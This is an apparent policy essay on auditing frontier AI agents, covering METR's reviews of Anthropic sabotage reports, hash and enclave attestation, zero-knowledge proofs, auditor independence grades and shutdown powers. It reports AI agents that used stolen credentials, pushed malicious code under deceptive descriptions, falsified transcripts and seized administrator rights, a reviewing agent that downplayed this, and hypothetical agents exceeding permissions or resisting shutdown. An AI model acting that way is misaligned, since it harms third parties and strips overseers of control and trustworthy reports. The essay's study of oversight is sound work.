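Private revision improves a report, but readers never see what was wrong with the draft. METR was more open about its next reviews, which covered two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to update the public report. In its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

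METR followed the same procedure in May for a section on the danger of models automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) expected the public version to include the changes covered by its updated review, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinions. That promise gives Anthropic a reason to publish what it showed METR.

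METR has documented its effect on the reports themselves, which Anthropic revised while an informed outsider was reading them. The reviews are much weaker evidence that METR changed how Anthropic trains or releases its models. The team now inside the company is better placed to influence training and releases, because it can examine practices as well as documents.

The May review also shows that a right to dispute redactions does not cover material a developer never put in its report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section. But the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff use its models, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An evaluator therefore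 also needs the right to tell readers what the developer omitted.

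## How an attestation stays tied to the model in use

The sample opinions on Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier examples, refer to "version 4.2", but the developer decides what that label covers. If the developer changes the tools or filters but keeps the label, customers will be relying on an opinion about an agent they no longer use.

### What the auditor has to identify

Agent M's behaviour depends on its weights, its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's request), its tools and permissions, and the filters and alarms around it. The auditor has to record all of these as they actually run. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. An auditor who had recorded only the package's name and version number would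 have missed this.

A cryptographic hash identifies a version more reliably than a name does. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An auditor can therefore print the hash of Agent M's weights in its report without revealing anything useful about them. Separate hashes for the system prompt, tool list and filters would show which part had changed.

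A hash can't show whether a change matters, because correcting a comma in the system prompt and deleting a safety instruction both produce a new code. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it rests on and which changes require a new evaluation. They add that nobody has yet agreed what those changes should be. For Agent M, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the attestation |
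|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | Ends |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Ends |
| A filter or alarm removed or loosened | Ends |
| A reworded system prompt | Suspended until the auditor reruns a sample of tests |
| A serious incident, even if nothing has changed | Suspended until the auditor has investigated |
| A new colour scheme for the customer's screen | None |

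Rewording a prompt belongs on the list, even if the change looks minor. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, more explicit instructions greatly reduced overstepping, and making instructions less explicit could increase it by as much.

If every change ended the attestation, a developer might put off an urgent security fix to keep its certificate. Suspending the attestation instead is a reasonable compromise, since the developer can release the fix at once and customers can see that the auditor hasn't yet checked it.

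### A model updated every six weeks

Suppose the developer updates Agent M's weights every six weeks, or eight to nine times a year. An annual audit that takes three months would start on version 4.2 and finish when customers were using version 4.4. Even the quarterly tests that the AIUC-1 standard requires would miss more than half of the versions.

Commissioning a new audit of every version would cost the developer roughly $2.6–5.2 million a year at the AAL-1 prices given earlier, and some audits would still be unfinished when the version they covered was replaced.

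Brundage and colleagues would instead base the timing of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Once or twice a year, the auditor would closely examine things that change slowly, such as the developer's release procedure and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest and alert the auditor if, for example, the hash of the running system prompt no longer matched the certificate.

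Frequent updates also weaken the statistical evidence about each version. If the auditor spreads the 3,000 customer sessions from the earlier example over a year of updates, each version gets about 350, and the upper bound on its breach rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. To restore the 0.1% bound for every version, the auditor would need about 26,000 sessions a year, far more than a small team could read without help from AI.

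Continuous monitoring is better for a product that changes this fast, but it usually relies on the developer's own computers to report which model they are running. A dishonest developer could make those computers report the certified model's hash while running a different model.

### Running the test on sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, makes that deception much harder. It is a sealed area inside a processor with encrypted memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens there. The chip can also sign a record of the software it loaded.

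Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other can use an enclave to run a test. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip calculates a hash of this software and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. The signed record also contains a new encryption key, which belongs to this enclave alone.
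3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software. The developer then encrypts the weights with the enclave's key, the auditor does the same with the test, and both send their files in.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and runs the test. It keeps the test apart from its other software, so that malicious code hidden in either party's files can't change the record.
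5. The enclave gives out a single overall score. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights and compares their hash with the log. It stops if they differ. Otherwise the customer receives a signed record with each answer, showing that it came from the tested model.

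In the AAL-2 example, the auditor could confirm only that customers were using the tested model on the dates it checked. With an enclave, customers can confirm that the tested model produced each answer. For an agent, the signed record would also have to cover the system prompt, tools and filters, because the weights are only part of what the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon enclaves without graphics chips, and produced about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, which is about 48 times as much. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. They also had to compress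 the model, which then scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the two may still behave differently.

Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of this overhead. On Nvidia's H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays about 21% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27–30% longer for a 30-billion-parameter one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the slowdown on the newer B200 at only 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a low figure. Producing and checking the signed record takes about 1.2 seconds for a processor and an H200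 graphics chip together, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

Trust is now a bigger obstacle than speed, because everyone has to rely on the company that made the chip and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of those enclaves could leak the weights or the test.

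### Proving it without trusting a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker relies on mathematics instead of trusting the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash of its weights, then runs the test and produces a proof that the answers came from applying those weights to the questions. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the developer proves each layer's computation separately, and the checker confirms that the layers fit together and that the weights belong to the model the developer announced.

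Such a proof can also keep the test questions secret from the public. But the developer will see them, because it has to run the test to produce the proof. An enclave can hide them from the developer too.

Zero-knowledge proofs are also much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the existing method zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. If each of Agent M's 1,000 tests needed a single run, the proofs would take four and a half days. But an agent might call its model 50 times in one session, and the proofs would then take about 225 days on the same hardware, during which Agent M would be updated five more times. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights.

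*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs whose size and checking time do not depend on the size of the model. That helps the auditor more than the developer, who still has to produce the proof. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs about training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, a developer can make the commitment to a model's weights once and reuse it in later audits. A developer that updates its model every six weeks, however, would need a new commitment for each version.

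### A genuine record of a poor test

Both techniques prove that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular score, but not that the test was a good one. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that strong safeguards on a badly designed audit produce "only well-attested irrelevance". If the imitation network for Agent M contained no stray passwords, an enclave would certify that the agent had stolen none. It would also certify a good result if the agent had behaved well because it recognised the test.

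A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that hashed web pages to detect changes and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its 8-megabyte limit. The hashes were correct, but only for the part that the software had read. If Agent M's logging software stopped in the same way, the signed log could omit a break-in at the end of a long session. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out.

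### Grading an audit's independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence. These concern who controls the auditor, whether the AI the auditor uses shares a model, software or safeguards with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Party | Underlying model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
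| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards and software | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, but shared software, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, maker and software | Signed records in a log that an outsider witnesses |
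| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components, plus fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from an enclave or a cryptographic proof |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, a regulator-appointed auditor would get 3 for party, but the overall grade would be 0 if it used the audited agent's own model to read the agent's own account of its work. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can get at most 1 for the underlying model. A named person must also sign the opinion, even if AI did much of the work.

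METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, best fits grade 2 for party. The investigators came from outside and took no fee, but they received free credits from OpenAI and had no enforceable right of access.

They get 0 for the underlying model because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. Most of the attacking agents ran on a different OpenAI model, so those transcripts might merit a 1, but the lowest grade counts.

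The evidence scores 1 because it came from logs that OpenAI controlled. Even that score may be too high, because agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator rights on the computers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

The audit's grades are therefore 2, 0 and 1, and its overall grade is 0, the same as an agent's report on itself would get. That seems too harsh for an investigation that uncovered so much. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades because of cases like this.

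### When the auditor uses the same model

Two copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If Agent M treats any password in a shared folder as permission to use it, a second copy reviewing the session log may not flag it. A hidden instruction that works on the first copy will often work on the second.

Wijk and colleagues found a similar case. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review it, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, though that approval had come from other agents. The investigators had no specific evidence that either Sol agent was deliberately misleading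 them.

Suppose Agent M and its AI auditor each overlook 10% of a certain kind of breach. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook 1%. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance that both miss a breach is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the 10% and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 1, the auditor misses everything that Agent M misses and adds nothing.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their mistakes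 were independent. In the Agent M example, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 4.5% of breaches get past both models. However, judging sentences is very different from auditing agents, and nobody has yet measured the correlation for audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how shared mistakes might affect a whole audit. In their model, an outside firm that uses the audited agent's model would catch and report 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an in-house team with independent models and enclave records would manage 51.6%. This suggests that a company gains little by hiring an outside auditor that relies on the company's own model. But the percentages follow from values they chose, and they warn against treating the results as real detection rates. The results also conflict with their own grading scheme, which gives the in-house team an overall grade of 1 even though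 it outperforms an audit that scores 2 on all three scales and catches 45.8%.

A model from another maker would have been a better choice than Sol for the Hugging Face transcripts, though OpenAI might have objected to sending them to a rival. An open-weight model running on a machine the investigators controlled would have avoided most of that problem.

Some checks need no AI. A short program could compare every system that Agent M contacted with the customer's written list, and it would flag a forbidden connection however reasonable the agent's excuse sounded. The program would miss an agent that deleted the wrong files on a permitted system, so the auditor would still need people, or models from other makers, to read a sample of the sessions.

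## Who checks the auditors, and what follows a bad finding

An auditor that didn't read those sessions could still sign a clean report on Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier examples, and customers would probably not notice. In other industries, a second body checks the auditor's work and can stop a bad auditor from practising. NPR reported in September that AI evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Most of the bodies that could enforce such rules don't exist yet.

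### Accrediting the certifiers

The most developed system for checking auditors covers the certification of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The audit team must understand how AI systems work and what can go wrong with them. The certifier must also be impartial, and the general standard forbids it from selling advice on the management systems it certifies.

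An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that a certifier meets these standards. Its assessors read some of the certifier's files and watch the certifier's staff carry out audits. The body can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation for poor work. Accreditation bodies also review one another, which helps certificates from one country gain acceptance in others.

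Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited American certifier. But accreditation is generally voluntary, so a consultancy without it can also issue certificates. Certification covers only the developer's routines, and nobody yet accredits auditors to give an opinion on whether a frontier model such as Agent M stays within its permissions.

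In other fields, accreditation bodies recognise testing laboratories, usually for particular test methods. The assessor needs an established method to check the laboratory against, and frontier AI has few. METR's standard measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor basis for accreditation because METR did not consider the measurement robust.

Researchers and industry figures founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023 to write a code of conduct, develop training and eventually certify auditors, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). A professional body can expel a member who breaks its code, but the auditor can carry on working unless the law or clients require membership.

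### Inspecting the audit files

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit public companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

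In the PCAOB's 2024 inspections, auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But financial auditors work with detailed standards and know that inspectors may read their files. AI auditors have neither advantage, so they are unlikely to do much better.

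Inspection would work well for catching an auditor that skipped some of its work on Agent M. Suppose the auditor claimed to have read 3,000 customer sessions but had opened only half of them. An inspector who picked ten sessions at random and checked the access records would miss the problem only about one time in a thousand (0.5^10). Checking whether the auditor understood what it read would take longer, because the inspector would have to read the sessions too.

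The PCAOB can inspect only a sample of audits, but an AI inspector could read the audit file on every frontier developer. If inspecting a file took a tenth of the effort of an AAL-2 audit, inspecting the audits of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost about $600,000 a year at the lowest audit price given earlier.

The board's reports give investors less information than they might want. They don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, and the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An AI inspector covering six companies would struggle to hide which ones had deficient audits, and customers would have good reason to want the names.

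A federal inspector would also be vulnerable to political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan did not survive the Senate. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how the Supreme Court has weakened the usual protections for expert agencies. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, ended the rule that let Congress protect such agencies' leaders from dismissal by the president. An earlier ruling, *Jarkesy*, moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to the courts. A fixed term for the head of CAISI, the federal testing centre, might therefore offer less protection than it seems. These rulings concern federal agencies, so California could still try to give a state inspector more independence.

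### When an auditor can lose its licence

In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing public companies, after accusing it of failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find other auditors, which was disruptive but possible because many firms could do the work.

An AI regulator might hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence. If three licensed firms each audited two of the six companies in the accord and one lost its licence, the other two would each have to take on a third company. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. He also notes that one of the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Instead of imposing a small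 fine or closing the firm, a regulator could bar the person who signed the report or stop the firm from taking new clients for a year.

Most AI auditors are currently unlicensed. California's advisers want the state to be able to revoke auditors' licences, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power.

| Check on the auditor | Auditors of US public companies | Frontier AI auditors, December 2026 |
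|---|---|---|
| Permission to practise | Registration with the PCAOB | Not generally needed; California is creating a register |
| Outside review of files | PCAOB inspection | None, except for accredited certifiers of management systems |
| Removal for bad work | Suspension or a bar | Certifiers can lose accreditation; others can lose clients |

An accounting firm that gives an opinion on an AI system under ISAE 3000 must follow its profession's rules and may face discipline for careless work. But the PCAOB's inspections of company audits don't cover that opinion.

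### Where an adverse report goes

Suppose a competent auditor finds two breaches in 3,000 sessions, and in one of them Agent M opened a third party's database. Under the criteria given earlier, that intrusion alone defeats the developer's claim, so the auditor issues an adverse opinion.

The developer's board committee will probably see the report first. Directors can tell managers to withdraw the agent, limit its permissions, or pay for a second audit after repairs. The accord leaves the choice to them, but a written warning makes it riskier to do nothing. In 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, which their insurers paid, after shareholders accused the board of neglecting safety before the 737 MAX crashes.

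A regulator's options after a bad finding depend on the law. Illinois will receive redacted audit reports from 2028 and can seek fines, while the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* shows how much US proposals for "independent verification" can differ on this point. The Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk, but OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, so it favours strong demand for their reports.

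Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government licence for every frontier model, based on an audit by an approved firm. If the government did not act on an audit within a set time, the audit would be treated as approved. This deadline would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous model by default. A safer rule would exclude adverse reports from automatic approval.

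In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government examiners check developers first, and that accredited private verifiers help only once their market is strong enough to resist capture. Even then, the government would decide whether a developer has met its obligations. A private auditor's mistake would therefore not settle the matter, but the government would need experts who could recognise the mistake.

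An insurer that received the report could raise the premium, exclude losses from unauthorised access, or refuse to renew the policy. Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes outside audits, expects insurers to demand evaluations and says "insurance moves fast," according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Pressure from insurers is more plausible for a leaked database than for a catastrophe, because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk, as an article in Fortune notes. A developer can also go without cover unless the law or its customers require it.

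Customers can switch off Agent M, take away its access to sensitive systems or buy another agent. A large customer's contract could give it the right to do this after an adverse opinion. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes how customers become tied to one AI supplier, for example by building software around its tools. Suppose a bank would need $3 million and six months to replace Agent M, and expects the breaches to cost it $500,000 over that time. It may keep the agent, especially if most of the harm falls on third parties.

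Members of the public have the least direct power. They can complain, avoid the company's products, or press legislators to act, but only if they learn of the report. The owner of the database that Agent M opened might have the strongest interest in the finding but no contractual right to see it.

### California's proposed shutdown order

If Agent M were attacking a power grid today, a fine next year or a better contract would not stop it. California's November report therefore proposes letting state officials order an AI model shut down immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model.

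The developer would have to try to contain the problem first. The state would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not act. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, describes a full shutdown as a last resort. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they might disable Agent M's internet access and leave its other functions running.

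The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily, but would have to obey in the meantime. The state would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

Suppose shutting down Agent M for a week would cost its customers $200 million, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. Considering only money, the shutdown would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of catastrophe greater than 0.04%. Requiring "compelling evidence" of an imminent threat is a much stricter test, so officials would sometimes wait too long. But a 0.04% threshold would let them halt almost any powerful model on a guess, or punish a company they disliked.

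The power also depends on preparation. Under the proposal, developers would work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access, and independent technical bodies would test these procedures regularly. The tests would check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report concedes that it would be hard to disable a model already running on independent servers. An order could stop the developer's own service, but it could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

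California has no such power yet, because the proposal needs legislation. Even if the legislation passes, most adverse audits would fall below the threshold. Two breaches in 3,000 sessions, for example, would justify tighter permissions and a deadline for repairs, but they would be weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator can check a clean audit report against other information. If an auditor found no breaches from July to September but the developer reported a break-in that happened in August, either the auditor missed it or somebody kept it from the auditor.

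California's SB 53 makes this comparison possible for the most serious events. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public can also report incidents, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). But the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so customers and rival auditors can't make the comparison.

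The law also sets a high threshold for what companies must report, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. In September Governor Newsom asked for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", like the recent attacks by AI agents. The November report recommends widening reporting and cutting the usual deadline to 48 hours. Early reports will contain mistakes because of the short deadline, so the state should expect developers to file corrections and shouldn't treat every one as evidence of a cover-up.

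The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), already counts some of these events as critical safety incidents. Its definition includes loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Agent M hid its use of a password from the alarm, the developer would first have to judge whether that met the definition, and a developer that wanted to avoid bad news could easily decide that it didn't.

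Employees may know about incidents that the developer never reported. Suppose 20 people know that the developer withheld a breach and the auditor went along with it, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. In the earlier example, where honesty would cost the auditor $5 million in expected fees, this would reduce the penalty needed to deter a false clean report from $50 million to about $11 million.

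Fear can undo this effect, because it discourages all 20 people at once. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the problem. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells an auditor that an alarm was off has weaker protection. CalMatters reports that California's advisers would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. Protecting disclosures to licensed auditors would particularly help prevent false clean reports, since auditors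 can't assess evidence that staff are afraid to show them. The auditor's own staff need protection too, because a junior member of the team may be the only person who knows that the lead auditor removed a finding.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory AI audits with weak enforcement. Employers there screen job applicants with software that can discriminate. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes one tool that marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's". Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

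The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

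For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide whether theirs do. Two employers could use the same software but only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the software's score.

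Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to withhold them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day. The maximum for one violation lasting a year is $547,500, so an employer that saw a 1% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of about $5,500.

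The law relied on job applicants to use the information and complain. Researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The city agency responsible had no central collection of reports and no power under the law to seek out violations.

The New York State Comptroller later examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which were published in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline,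 and 75% never reached the agency. The agency's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These are ordinary administrative failures, and the agency has agreed to fix most of them. They don't show that bias audits are useless. But an applicant who trusted the system would have relied on the employer to admit that the law applied, the auditor to choose sensible methods, and the agency to catch potential problems, most of which it missed.

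### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The list is public, so anyone can see whose report is missing.

The act has stricter independence rules than New York's. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also can't sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it. The Commission can demand information from auditors, but the act created no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect their files.

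The companies published the first audits in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. The auditors gave reasonable assurance and reached a separate conclusion on each obligation. One failure makes the overall opinion negative, and X and several other companies received negative opinions. These auditors were therefore willing to criticise the companies that paid them. Some gave no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, though many readers would have considered those matters the most important.

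A platform that receives recommendations has a month to say how it will follow them or explain why it won't. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits appeared, so the penalty began with the regulator's own work. The audits may have helped officials elsewhere.

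### Whether a compulsory audit changes behaviour

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) doubts that auditing alone will make AI companies safer. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

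A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote in September warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", requirements that only established companies can afford. It also observes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. An auditor working only on catastrophes might see that Agent M rejected women's job applications and have no reason to report it.

A related worry is that companies will do the minimum. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* argues that an audit can become "proxy compliance", where the auditor and the company both benefit from looking rigorous whether or not the work reduces harm. The paper offers hypotheses to test and does not estimate how often this happens. New York's law gives the worry some support, since an employer could comply fully without making its software any fairer.

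Supporters of compulsory audits reply that voluntary ones reach only companies willing to have them. Meta, for example, did not sign the EU's Code of Practice and, as of May, had not joined CAISI's testing agreements. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so a voluntary system is likely to miss some of the companies that most need checking.

The reply is persuasive, but a legal duty isn't enough if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies. New York's law was compulsory, but employers had so much discretion that it worked almost like a voluntary scheme. Frontier AI laws should do better because they set thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending. A public list of the companies covered, like the Commission's, would make evasion even harder.

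That would get the audits done, but Bogen asks what happens when an evaluator finds a problem. In Gujarat, the plants that risked the harshest penalties cut pollution most after accurate audits. A comparable rule for Agent M might require the developer to repair the fault within 30 days and restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime. The auditor would then retest the agent, and the restrictions would stay until it passed.
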